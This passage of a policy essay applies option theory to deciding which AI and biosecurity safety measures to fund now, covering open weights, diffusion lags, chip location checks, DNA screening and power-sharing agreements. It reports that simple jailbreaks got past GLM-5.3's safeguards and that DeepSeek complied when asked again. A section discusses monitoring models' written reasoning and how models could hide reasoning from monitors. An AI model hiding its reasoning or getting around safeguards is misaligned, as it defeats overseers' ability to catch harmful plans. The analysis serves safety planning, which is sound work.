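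Catastrophes can reverse this conclusion. Pindyck's survey describes a 1994 model by Harry Clarke and William Reed in which a disaster permanently reduces welfare to zero. If pollution doesn't affect the yearly chance of disaster, people should pollute more, since restraint can't postpone it. If the chance rises steeply with the amount of pollutant, they should pollute less. If it rises gently, either could be right. Pindyck complains that the catastrophes in such models are largely assumed and not inferred from evidence. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, still described the effect of sunk costs as often the larger of the two, and set out to re-examine it with a tipping point.

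The climate results are probably a fair guide to AI dangers that build up slowly, but they are a poor guide to theft of a model's weights, because a single theft during the delay can cause all the damage.

### Epstein's condition

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general condition for whether the prospect of better information should make people commit more or less today. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) states it clearly.

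Let x be the size of today's commitment, such as the share of a valley to develop or the length of a sea wall to build. Let y be the later choice, and let z₁, z₂ and so on be the possible states of the world. After some news arrives, the planner gives each state zᵢ a probability ξᵢ. The best result the planner can then expect is

J(x, ξ) = max over y of Σ ξᵢ B(x, y, zᵢ)

where B is the later benefit. The slope ∂J/∂x is the amount that a little more commitment today adds to this later result, and it is negative if the commitment gets in the way. Epstein's condition has two parts, and assumes that J is concave and smooth in x:

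- If ∂J/∂x is concave in the probabilities ξ, better information lowers the best x, or leaves it unchanged.
- If ∂J/∂x is convex in ξ, better information raises the best x, or leaves it unchanged.

A concave curve bends downwards, like an arch, and a convex curve bends upwards, like a bowl. More informative news moves the planner's beliefs further up or down from the original guess, but the average belief stays the same. This wider spread lowers the average height of a concave curve across those beliefs and raises that of a convex curve.

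In the valley example, if p is the chance that development turns out well, developing later is worth 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40 on average. When this is positive, the planner will develop everything later anyway, so having developed early makes no difference. When it is negative, the planner bears the loss because early development can't be undone. The slope, which is the effect of early development on later value, is therefore the smaller of 0 and 100p − 40. Plotted against p, it forms an arch (it is concave). Without learning, p stays at ½ and the slope is 0. With full learning, p becomes 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the slope averages ½ × 0 + ½ × (−40) = −20. The prospect of learning therefore reduces the value of early development by 20, which is the shadow tax described earlier.

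The valley calculation can also apply to precautions. Suppose a permanent sea wall would be worth 60 to a town if floods get worse, and would cost it 40 in lost harbour trade if they don't. If the town can build the wall just as easily in ten years, the prospect of learning whether floods will get worse reduces the value of building now by 20.

But suppose the town must lay the wall's foundations now or never, and can decide later whether to build on them. The slope is now the larger of 0 and 100p − 40, which is convex (bowl-shaped). Without learning, the foundations are worth 10, because the town would build on them without knowing whether floods will get worse. With learning, they are worth ½ × 60 = 30, because the town builds only if floods get worse. The prospect of better information therefore adds 20 to the value of this precaution.

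Expecting to know more in ten years is a reason to delay precautions that commit the buyer, such as building the whole wall, and to take now those that leave the buyer a choice, such as laying the foundations.

Many problems satisfy neither part of the condition. Ulph and Ulph showed that this is true of even the simplest model of global warming, so Epstein's theorem cannot settle what to do about warming. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the effect may still be present in problems that fail it. Narain and colleagues argue that irreversibility favours flexibility in more cases than economists had concluded from the condition.

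### When does scientific uncertainty justify early prevention?

People's attitudes to risk can also change the answer. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use may cause harm later, while scientists gradually learn how harmful it is. They found that this scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their *absolute risk aversion*. If u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming an amount c, and each prime mark stands for one more derivative, then

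absolute risk aversion = −u″(c) / u′(c)

prudence = −u‴(c) / u″(c)

Risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes a gamble, while prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them set something aside. Expecting to learn has two opposing effects on how much a society sacrifices today. The society can adapt to what it learns, so it has less need to sacrifice now. But its future consumption will also vary with what it learns, and a prudent society sets more aside to prepare for that.

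A common formula for well-being is u(c) = c^(1−a) / (1−a), where a higher a means more aversion to risk. Risk aversion is then a/c and prudence is (a + 1)/c, so the condition that prudence exceeds twice risk aversion holds only when a is below 1. If a is 0.5, prudence is 1.5/c and twice the risk aversion is 1/c, so the prospect of learning supports earlier prevention. If a is 2, prudence is 3/c and twice the risk aversion is 4/c, so the condition fails. Climate economists commonly set a at 1 or more. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

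Narain and colleagues object that this result rests on Epstein's theorem, and so establishes only a sufficient condition, not the necessary one that was claimed. They also question whether risk aversion is responsible. In the common formula, a single number sets both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption from year to year. They simulated savers for whom the two attitudes could differ, and found that the prospect of learning reduced early saving only among those unwilling to shift consumption between years, whatever their attitude to risk.

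A ministry or foundation that simply adds up expected dollars has neither attitude. Its decision depends on the sunk costs and the lasting harm.

### Impossible to undo, or only expensive?

Some changes are physically irreversible, such as the extinction of a species or the release of a model's weights. Others can be reversed with effort, as when a company removes a safety check from its software and later has to rebuild it.

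The difference between impossible and expensive restoration can matter little to the decision. If restoring the valley cost 50, the planner would accept the loss of 40 instead, so restoration might as well be impossible. A permanent change also does little to limit later choices if nobody will want to reverse it. Pindyck's survey makes this point about carbon dioxide. If costs and benefits rise in proportion to emissions, being unable to remove past emissions matters only if people might one day want emissions below zero. If deep cuts cost disproportionately more than shallow ones, it matters sooner, because a modest cut today can avoid a much more expensive one later.

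When reversal is possible but expensive, the prospect of learning can even favour taking the risky step. Suppose developing the valley now gains 9, the later chance of success is 20%, and restoration costs 10. The later payoffs are still 60 for success and −40 for failure.

- A planner who will learn nothing should preserve the valley. Developing it gains 9, but the planner would then pay 10 to restore it, since keeping it developed would lose 20 on average. The total is −1, against 0 for preserving.
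- A planner who will learn the truth should develop. That is worth 9 + 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 13, while preserving and learning first is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12.

Learning helps the early developer here because a developer who learns that development has turned out well can avoid paying for restoration. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, concludes that when each unit of damage costs a fixed amount to repair, there is no general rule for whether better information should increase or reduce development today. He suggests this may be why serious scholars have disagreed about global warming.

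Often nobody knows whether a step is reversible. For example, an AI developer that withdraws a model may not know whether a rival has already used the model's answers to train an imitation. Mäler shows that under this uncertainty, the right amount of development lies between what would be right if the change were certainly reversible and what would be right if it were certainly permanent. The more likely the change is to be permanent, the less development there should be. This holds even if the planner expects no new information.

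In the original valley example, suppose restoration costs 10 if it is possible, and there is a probability s that it is impossible. The expected loss after bad news is 40s + 10(1 − s) = 10 + 30s. Developing now is better only if this loss is below 20, so s must be below one third. A small chance that a step is permanent is therefore not enough to rule it out, but a chance below one half can be.

Good records can help decision-makers who don't know where a tipping point lies. In *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), those who can observe past actions can reconstruct how the danger built up and follow the best path from there.

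### A test for any safety measure

A buyer deciding whether to pay for a measure now or reconsider it next year can ask three questions.

1. **Which side is harder to undo?** Compare the harm that could begin during the delay, and that buying the measure later would not repair, with the spending that the buyer could not recover.
2. **By how much?** Let L be the expected value of that harm, including any part of it that continues after the delay. Let S be the unrecoverable spending.
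3. **What will the buyer learn in time?** Let q be the chance that news arriving before next year's decision would persuade the buyer not to get the measure at all.

Ignoring interest, the buyer should pay now if L is greater than q × S, because buying early wastes S only if the news would have changed the buyer's choice.

Delaying the weight security described earlier by a year loses $24 million of protection, while buying it now can waste at most its $10 million price. Buying now would be right even if next year's news were certain to show that the security was no longer needed.

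Suppose a buyer is considering a $10 million test centre for a danger that nobody has yet seen, and $8 million of that would go on specialised equipment with no resale value. There is an even chance that a year's research will show the centre to be unnecessary, and the delay adds $1 million of expected harm. The expected saving from waiting, q × S, is $4 million, which exceeds the added harm, so the buyer should wait. If it could rent the equipment and leave only $1 million unrecoverable, q × S would fall to $0.5 million and it should open the centre now. It should also open the centre now if no useful research is due within the year, since q would be zero and it would face the same choice next year with no better evidence.

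## Which AI safety measures stop working after a certain point?

To tell which measures can wait, a buyer needs to know what could stop each one from working, and how soon. There are six common causes:

- Someone publishes or steals the model's weights.
- Other developers build models with the same capability.
- Customers install large numbers of machines that nobody can easily refit.
- The time left becomes shorter than the measure's lead time.
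- The parties to a possible agreement find out which of them will lead.
- A technical condition that the measure relies on disappears.

### Published and stolen weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, improve its filters when someone gets around them, and ban abusive users, as the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does little to make up for this, because people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

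Some developers publish highly capable models with weak safeguards. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. But the AI Security Institute also found weak safeguards in another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when testers asked again.

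*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists unlearning among the protections that are more difficult to undo. Unlearning takes particular knowledge out of a model, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses. The developer has to apply it before publishing the model, but chooses the release date and can postpone it until the work is finished.

Model weights can be stolen or leaked without warning. Meta initially gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, but the weights were on the public internet a week later. Better security after a theft or leak can still protect the developer's next model. For each model, weight security is mostly useful until others catch up.

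US law is unlikely to extend that period soon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that US policymakers debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### How quickly do others catch up?

A developer can check who its customers are before giving them a model with strong hacking skills. This works while only a few companies have such models. It loses most of its effect once a similar model is free to download, even if no one has stolen any developer's weights.

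The usual way to estimate how long this takes is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

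Closed developers had Kimi's level of ability to themselves for 64 days before its weights came out on 4 November. For planning a safety measure, this lag is more useful than the 93-day figure, which is the age of the best ability anyone can download and grows daily until a better open model appears. Other open models took longer. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Raschka puts several of the main open releases roughly two to six months behind.

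Estimates of the average gap between open and closed models fall inside that range. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks each model can complete. It also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this projection is a weak basis for planning because Epoch AI found the gap growing.

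The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months before. Fasano and colleagues count only five months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attack tools from start to finish. But they measure how long that one skill took to spread, while Barry compares overall scores, and GLM-5.3 could have the skill without being as good at it as Mythos Preview. On Barry's figure, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear in March or early April 2027, near the end of the January-to-April range that the AI Security Institute's figures gave.

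All these estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model became public. Laboratories may already have had the same ability in private, so the gap between arrival and diffusion may be longer than the measured lag. Outsiders can't use the extra time unless the laboratory tells them about the ability. The measured lag may also overstate the gap, because the AI Security Institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models, and attackers might.

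Price matters as well as access. One long attempt to break into the institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Defenders can also use the lag. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They can keep looking for flaws after an open model appears, but attackers will then be looking for the same ones.

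### The frontier and a fixed capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier (the most capable models at any given time) from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner attack a power grid. The distinction helps predict which restrictions will last. A frontier rule keeps applying to a handful of large companies because the best model gets more expensive to train every year. But reaching any fixed capability gets cheaper, so a rule about it has to cover more and more people.

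Estimates of training efficiency show how fast this happens. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse put the fall in the computing needed for a given level of performance at roughly a factor of three a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base this on past trends. If computing prices stay the same, the time for a training cost to fall from C to B is

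t = ln(C / B) / ln 3

where t is in years and ln is the natural logarithm. A capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years and $1 million in a little over four. The history of OpenAI's GPT-3 fits this rate. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. By 2024, Bernardi and colleagues could cite a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had used more computing than GPT-3.

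Requiring a licence to train any model above a fixed danger level would be practical at first but very intrusive later. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

A rule tied to a fixed level of AI capability works only for a limited time. Falling training costs give regulators a few years, but the publication of weights gives them a few months, because someone who downloads a model doesn't have to train it. At present, the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models is therefore a better guide to how long the rule will last than the cost of training.

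### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner thinks it is unrealistic to try to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to do this by tracking chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. She proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the limited time after people learn what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and before attackers can do it.

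Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back the release of weights. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it arrives. In simple terms:

buffer = warning before arrival + lag between arrival and diffusion

A measure can be ready in time only if its lead time is no longer than the buffer. With a six-month lag and no warning, a government could install new software filters but probably couldn't train a corps of inspectors. A year's warning would extend the buffer to 18 months, which might be enough to train the inspectors. Forecasting is therefore worth paying for, even though it doesn't directly prevent attacks.

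Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its Deep Research system as "on the cusp" of doing so. Anthropic judged only later, in September 2026, that one of its own models had probably crossed a similar threshold. A buyer who waited for that judgment instead of acting on the earlier warning would have lost the time in between.

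Toner suggests training the operators of power and water systems to expect AI-driven attacks, planning for recovery, and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures adaptation, because they reduce the harm from a capability without restricting who has it. These measures remain useful after the capability spreads. For example, staff who can recognise a fraudulent email are useful whichever model wrote it. But adaptation can still come too late, since an attack may happen before staff are trained.

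Toner thinks defenders can sometimes rely on having newer AI than the attackers, but counts this as one way to use the buffer rather than as an objection to needing one. Even if defenders always have newer AI, somebody still has to build the defensive tools and persuade a hospital or water company to install them.

She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. It could end without any new release if someone discovers a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

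### Chips and DNA machines already in use

A location check lets an exporter or government find out whether an advanced AI chip is still where its buyer said it would be. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is considering, would require such checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the bill would allow inspections, statements by the company, or signals from the chip itself. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, is a member of that group. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said that people from Nvidia had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this.

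Supporters hope to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding to it a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Even if the Chip Security Act passes this month, its requirement for a security mechanism on exported chips might not apply until December 2027. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, unlike surprise visits.

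Chips sold in the meantime may go unchecked for years. The quoted text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it appears to leave out chips that stay where they are. Some of the permitted mechanisms are software, which honest owners could add later but smugglers would want to avoid.

To see the effect of a year's delay, suppose customers abroad install 1 million advanced chips this year, 2 million next year and 4 million the year after. If the checks start next year, 1 million of the 7 million chips will lack them, or 14%. If the checks start a year later, 3 million will lack them, or 43%. The loss is partly temporary, though. If sales kept doubling, the 3 million unchecked chips would be less than 10% of the total after two more years, and they would be the oldest and slowest.

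Location checks are a frontier measure in Toner's sense. Training the most capable models may take hundreds of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. But Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from running a downloaded model on eight chips in a basement. She does see some promise in building checks into chips to verify an agreement between the United States and China, though engineers would first need to do much more work on them.

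DNA synthesis has a similar problem, though there are fewer machines and they are replaced more slowly. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A company can start screening orders at any time, so this measure is fairly durable, though it does nothing about DNA already sold. A laboratory with its own synthesiser doesn't need to place orders, so the manufacturer has to build screening into the machine. After the machine is delivered, the manufacturer may have no practical way to add screening.

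President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tied federal research money to buying from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in May 2025 he told his science office to revise or replace the screening framework. A funder with limited money should probably try to influence the design of new machines first, because a machine sold without screening can stay that way for as long as it lasts, while order screening can begin later.

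### Measures with long lead times

Some measures expire because there isn't enough time left to finish them. The clearest case is Toner's suggestion to build facilities that can quickly scale up production of a new vaccine. Suppose such a plant takes three years to build and the buffer for a biological danger is 18 months. Construction would have to start 18 months before anyone had a clear forecast of the danger, so the buyer has to justify the plant by the general chance of a pandemic rather than by evidence about a particular model.

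The case is easier to make because the plant would also protect people from natural outbreaks. A plant finished too late for the first AI-assisted attack could still help in the next one. In August 2025, however, the US health department said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in all. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines quickly to a new virus.

Inspectors also take time to recruit and train. If Congress passed a chip law that relied on site visits, the visits would accomplish little until inspectors knew how to carry them out. This is one reason to build a government's capacity for enforcement before deciding exactly what rules it will enforce. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations.

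More capable AI may not shorten these lead times much. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that people need time to learn. An AI system could draft a treaty in an afternoon, but ministers would still have to agree to it.

### Agreements before anyone knows who will lead

Rivals may find it easier to promise to share power while each could still lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever country first builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it.

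A small calculation shows when this preference disappears. Suppose a country values a share s of the future at √s, so the first part of its share matters most. The winner takes everything if there is no agreement, but only 80% if there is one, with the other 20% going to the loser.

- If each country has an even chance of winning, having no agreement is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 to each.
- The agreement is worth ½ × √0.8 + ½ × √0.2 = 0.67 to each, so both should sign.

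If a country puts its chance of winning at p, the agreement is worth p√0.8 + (1 − p)√0.2 to it, and going without is worth p. The country prefers the agreement only while p is below about 0.81. An agreement therefore stops being possible once either side puts its own chance above that level, which could happen well before anyone wins. If both sides are overconfident, an agreement may never be possible, because each could put its own chance at 85%. A country that cares only about its average share would refuse whenever it thought it was more likely than not to win.

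The calculation also assumes that the winner will keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard. After the window closes, the losing side has to rely on the winner's goodwill.

The chance to shape more modest agreements can end when countries set a precedent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Countries are also setting norms for autonomous weapons now. After negotiations end, people can still argue for an amendment, but they have to persuade governments that have already organised themselves around the first version.

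### Readable reasoning

Many AI models write intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. A developer can have people or another AI system read those steps for signs that the model is planning something harmful. This monitoring is cheap to set up and can reveal a plan before the model acts on it.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the written steps reflect what produces the answer. Models already do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers might make the written part less informative by rewarding models for reasoning that looks harmless, or by designing models that carry information between steps as numbers instead of words. A more capable model may also need to write less to solve the same problem.

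Nobody can say when this window will close, and it may close gradually without anyone noticing. A developer can help keep it open by not training models on how their reasoning looks and by regularly testing whether a monitor still catches planted misbehaviour. If the reasoning stops being informative, the developer can still monitor what a model does, but will have less warning.

The table sets out the main measures and what a late buyer could still get from each.

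| What closes the window | Measure | Status in 2025–2026 | Lead time | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of weights | Tests and unlearning before release | Developers still publish highly capable models, some with weak safeguards | Developer can delay release to fit | Almost none for that model, but lessons for the next |
| Theft of weights | Weight security | OpenAI encrypts training checkpoints | Must be ready before an unknown date | Protects later models |
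| Diffusion | Checks on customers | Main open models trail by about 2–6 months overall, and GLM-5.3 by 6–7 months on hacking | Short | Delays access to newer capabilities |
| Chips already installed | Location checks | Under negotiation in Congress in December 2026 | Up to a year after a law passes | Covers new chips |
| DNA synthesisers already installed | Built-in screening | US order on screening revoked in January 2025, revision of the framework ordered that May | Time to redesign machines | Covers new machines, and companies can still screen orders |
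| Too little time to build | Vaccine capacity | US began winding down 22 mRNA projects in August 2025 | Years | Helps in later outbreaks |
| Too little time to train | Inspectors | Chip bill would allow site audits | Months to years | High if the rules still need enforcing |
| Knowledge of who will lead | Power-sharing agreement | A proposal | Often years | Depends on the leader's goodwill |
| Loss of readable reasoning | Monitoring of written reasoning | Usable, but with no guarantee that it will last | Short | Developer can still monitor actions |

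### Which problems can wait for better AI?

One could argue that the only urgent task is to make sure that superintelligence is helpful, and that almost all of this other work should wait. On this view, the other work won't matter if superintelligence is hostile, and a helpful superintelligence can do it better than people can.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. If AI will soon speed up the discovery of drugs enormously, searching for drugs by hand today has limited value, since the work helps only until the AI arrives. They also see little point in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect late, although they would like a few people to develop expertise in it. For other problems, they ask questions like these:

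1. Will the problem arise before AI can deal with it? A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. More capable AI couldn't easily correct this later, because the group would control it.
2. Will a chance to deal with the problem disappear first? This could happen because governments set a precedent, because the work takes years, or because the parties learn who will lead.
3. Can work now change when people get help from AI, who gets it, or what kind of help it is? For example, rules on purchasing and data privacy may keep officials from using the best models at an important moment, and someone could revise those rules now.

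If the answer to any of these questions is yes, there is a case for starting early. But the third question is very broad. Almost any useful research might make AI's help available a little sooner, so a yes to that question doesn't show that a project should be funded before the others. Buyers still have to rank the projects by how much value each would lose if delayed.

Waiting can make a safety measure cheaper, even one that loses value with time. Suppose a government wants to check its power grid's software for flaws. The work costs $10 million now, but AI will bring the price down to $2 million in a year, so waiting saves $8 million. If the check would prevent an attack that does $500 million of damage, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that attack during the year is below 8 / 500 = 1.6%. Open models are only a few months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, so a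 government may not be able to assume the chance is that low.

The saving is also mostly on labour. AI might find the flaws for a fifth of the price, but the grid operator would still have to give permission, list its equipment and schedule partial shutdowns. The government could start on those steps now and leave the search until the price falls. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest collecting specialist data and defining questions in advance, so that AI can start on a problem as soon as it is able to.

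## How can measures with closing windows be ranked?

To rank measures by what each would lose through delay, a buyer has to compare paying for each measure now with deciding next year, when the buyer will have better information but the window may have closed. Option theory offers a simple way to put numbers on both plans. The resulting rule is an illustration, not an established formula of AI policy.

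### Buy now or decide next year?

Let p be the chance that the measure will prove necessary, B its benefit if it does, and c its cost, which the buyer cannot recover. Then

value of buying now = pB − c

By next year, news will have changed the chance of need from p to p′. The buyer will then pay only if p′B is greater than c, and only if the window is still open. If q is the chance that the window closes during the year (and no longer, as in the earlier test, the chance of discouraging news), then

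value of deciding next year = (1 − q) × E[max(p′B − c, 0)]

Suppose a government could pay a manufacturer to build screening into a new DNA synthesiser, but only before the machine goes on sale. The screening would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million of harm if someone tried to make a dangerous virus with one of the machines. The estimated chance of such an attempt is 30%. A year of research would change that estimate to either 50% or 10%, with equal probability.

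The *break-even probability*, at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost, is 20 / 100 = 20%. The government would therefore buy the screening after bad news and drop it after good news.

- Buying now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10.
- Deciding next year is worth (1 − q) × [½ × (50 − 20) + ½ × 0] = 15(1 − q).

Buying now is better if 10 is greater than 15(1 − q), which means the chance of closure, q, is above one third. Comparing what waiting saves with what it risks gives the same answer. After good news, an early buyer would have wasted 10 on average, so waiting saves ½ × 10 = 5. If the window closes, the government loses the 15 it expected from deciding later, so it should buy now if 15q is greater than 5.

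This is Traeger's test with a closing window added. The net present value is 10, the quasi-option value is 5(1 − q) and the simple option value is 10(1 − q). Buying now passes the test when the net present value is greater than the sum of the two option values. The closing window reduces both option values by the same proportion without changing the value of buying now.

How much closure risk the government should accept depends on how much the year's research could change its mind. In every row of the next table, the average chance that the measure will be needed is 30%, and buying now is worth 10.

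| Chance of need after good or bad news | Value of deciding next year if the window stays open | Buy now if the chance of closure is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% either way | 10 | 0% |
| 20% or 40% | 10 | 0% |
| 10% or 50% | 15 | 33% |
| 0% or 60% | 20 | 50% |

In the second row, the research produces information, but it is worth nothing to the government because the screening would be worth its price even if the news were good. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, found the same asymmetry in a model of companies deciding when to adopt AI. Greater uncertainty about future progress, with the average unchanged, raised the value of waiting but did not change the value of full deployment today. So uncertainty about the future is a reason to wait rather than act now, unless the uncertainty is about the window.

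Interest makes a small difference. At 5% a year, the threshold in the main example falls from 33% to 30%.

### When the warning and the closure come together

The one-third threshold depends on the assumption that the window is equally likely to close after good news and after bad. This assumption will often be wrong. If engineers find a way to make the synthesiser print long sequences reliably, the machine will be both more dangerous and ready for sale sooner.

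Suppose the window can close only in the high-danger case, where the chance of closure is r. Deciding next year is then worth ½ × (1 − r) × 30 = 15(1 − r), so the government should buy now if r is above one third. Because the high-danger case has only an even chance of happening, the overall chance of closure is r/2, and the government should buy now if that overall chance is above one sixth.

The threshold halves because every closure now happens when the government would have wanted the screening. Before, half of the closures happened after good news, when it would have dropped the screening anyway and lost nothing. In general, if q(p′) is the chance of closure given the news,

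value of deciding next year = E[(1 − q(p′)) × max(p′B − c, 0)]

Theft of a model's weights is more extreme, because the event that closes the window is the harm that the measure would have prevented. Take weight security with the same figures, so that it costs 20, a theft does 100 of harm, and the chance of theft is 50% in the high-danger case and 10% in the other. Suppose that, of the 50%, a chance r falls within the coming year, while the low-danger case has no theft that soon. A buyer who waits still gets to prevent the later thefts, and pays only if there has been no theft yet. In the high-danger case that is worth

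(0.5 − r) × 100 − (1 − r) × 20 = 30 − 80r

The high-danger case has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth 15 − 40r. Buying now is worth 10, which is better than waiting if r is above one eighth, meaning that the overall chance of theft this year is above one sixteenth. A buyer who used the one-third rule here would keep waiting until the chance of theft was more than five times that threshold.

A window can also close when the news is good. A legislature that would fund a measure this year may lose interest after twelve quiet months. The buyer loses nothing in this model, because after good news it no longer wants the measure, so waiting is still worth 15. Bad news can even open a window, as when a disaster persuades politicians to pass a law they had refused to consider. A buyer therefore needs to estimate the chance of closure in the cases where it would want the measure, because the average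 over all cases can be too high or too low.

### Two measures and one budget

The government could also fund a durable measure, a scheme to compensate victims of an attack with a synthesised virus. Like screening, it costs 20 and has the same chances of being needed. It is worth 160 if someone carries out such an attack. The government has 20 to spend this year and 20 next year. The screening window has a 50% chance of closing, regardless of the news.

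Buying the compensation scheme now is worth 0.3 × 160 − 20 = 28. Deciding on it next year is worth ½ × (80 − 20) + ½ × 0 = 30, because the government would skip it after good news.

*Loss from deferral* is the value of buying a measure now minus the value of deciding on it one period later.

| Measure | Buy now | Decide next year | Loss from deferral | Loss from deferral per dollar | Expected benefit per dollar |
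|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening (expiring) | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| Compensation (durable) | 28 | 30 | −2 | −0.10 | 2.4 |

Ranking by benefit per dollar puts compensation first, for a total benefit of 28 + 7.5 = 35.5. Ranking by loss from deferral per dollar puts screening first, for a total of 10 + 30 = 40. Compensation is by far the better purchase on its own, but its benefit rises from 28 to 30 if the government waits until next year, while the benefit of screening falls from 10 to 7.5.

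The rule also works for longer lists. If N is a measure's value when the buyer pays now and D is its value when the buyer decides next year, then a plan's total value is the sum of D over all the measures plus the sum of N − D over those bought this year. The first sum is the same for every plan, so the best plan makes the second as large as the budget allows. Since N − D is the loss from deferring a measure, the buyer should choose the measures that avoid the most loss per dollar.

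Dividing by cost is a shortcut that can fail when single measures take up a large share of the budget. Suppose the budget is 20. One measure costs 12 and would lose 6 by waiting, while two others cost 10 each and would lose 4 each. The first has the best ratio, but buying it leaves 8, which is too little to buy either of the others. Buying the other two avoids a loss of 8 instead of 6. A buyer with a short list can compare every combination it can afford.

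The better order in this example also depends on g, the chance that next year's budget arrives. Screening first is worth 10 + 30g and compensation first 28 + 7.5g, so screening should come first only if g is above 80%. That condition is hard to meet for a foundation with one main donor or a ministry facing an election.

The ranking also depends on whether the government can carry unspent money over to next year. If unspent money goes back to the treasury, the government should buy screening first whenever its chance of closure is above 20%. This threshold is lower than the one third for screening alone, because the money would otherwise go to a compensation scheme that is better left until next year. If the government can carry money over, it should buy neither measure this year when the chance of closure is below one third, and decide on both next year with 40 to spend.

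### The same logic in scheduling

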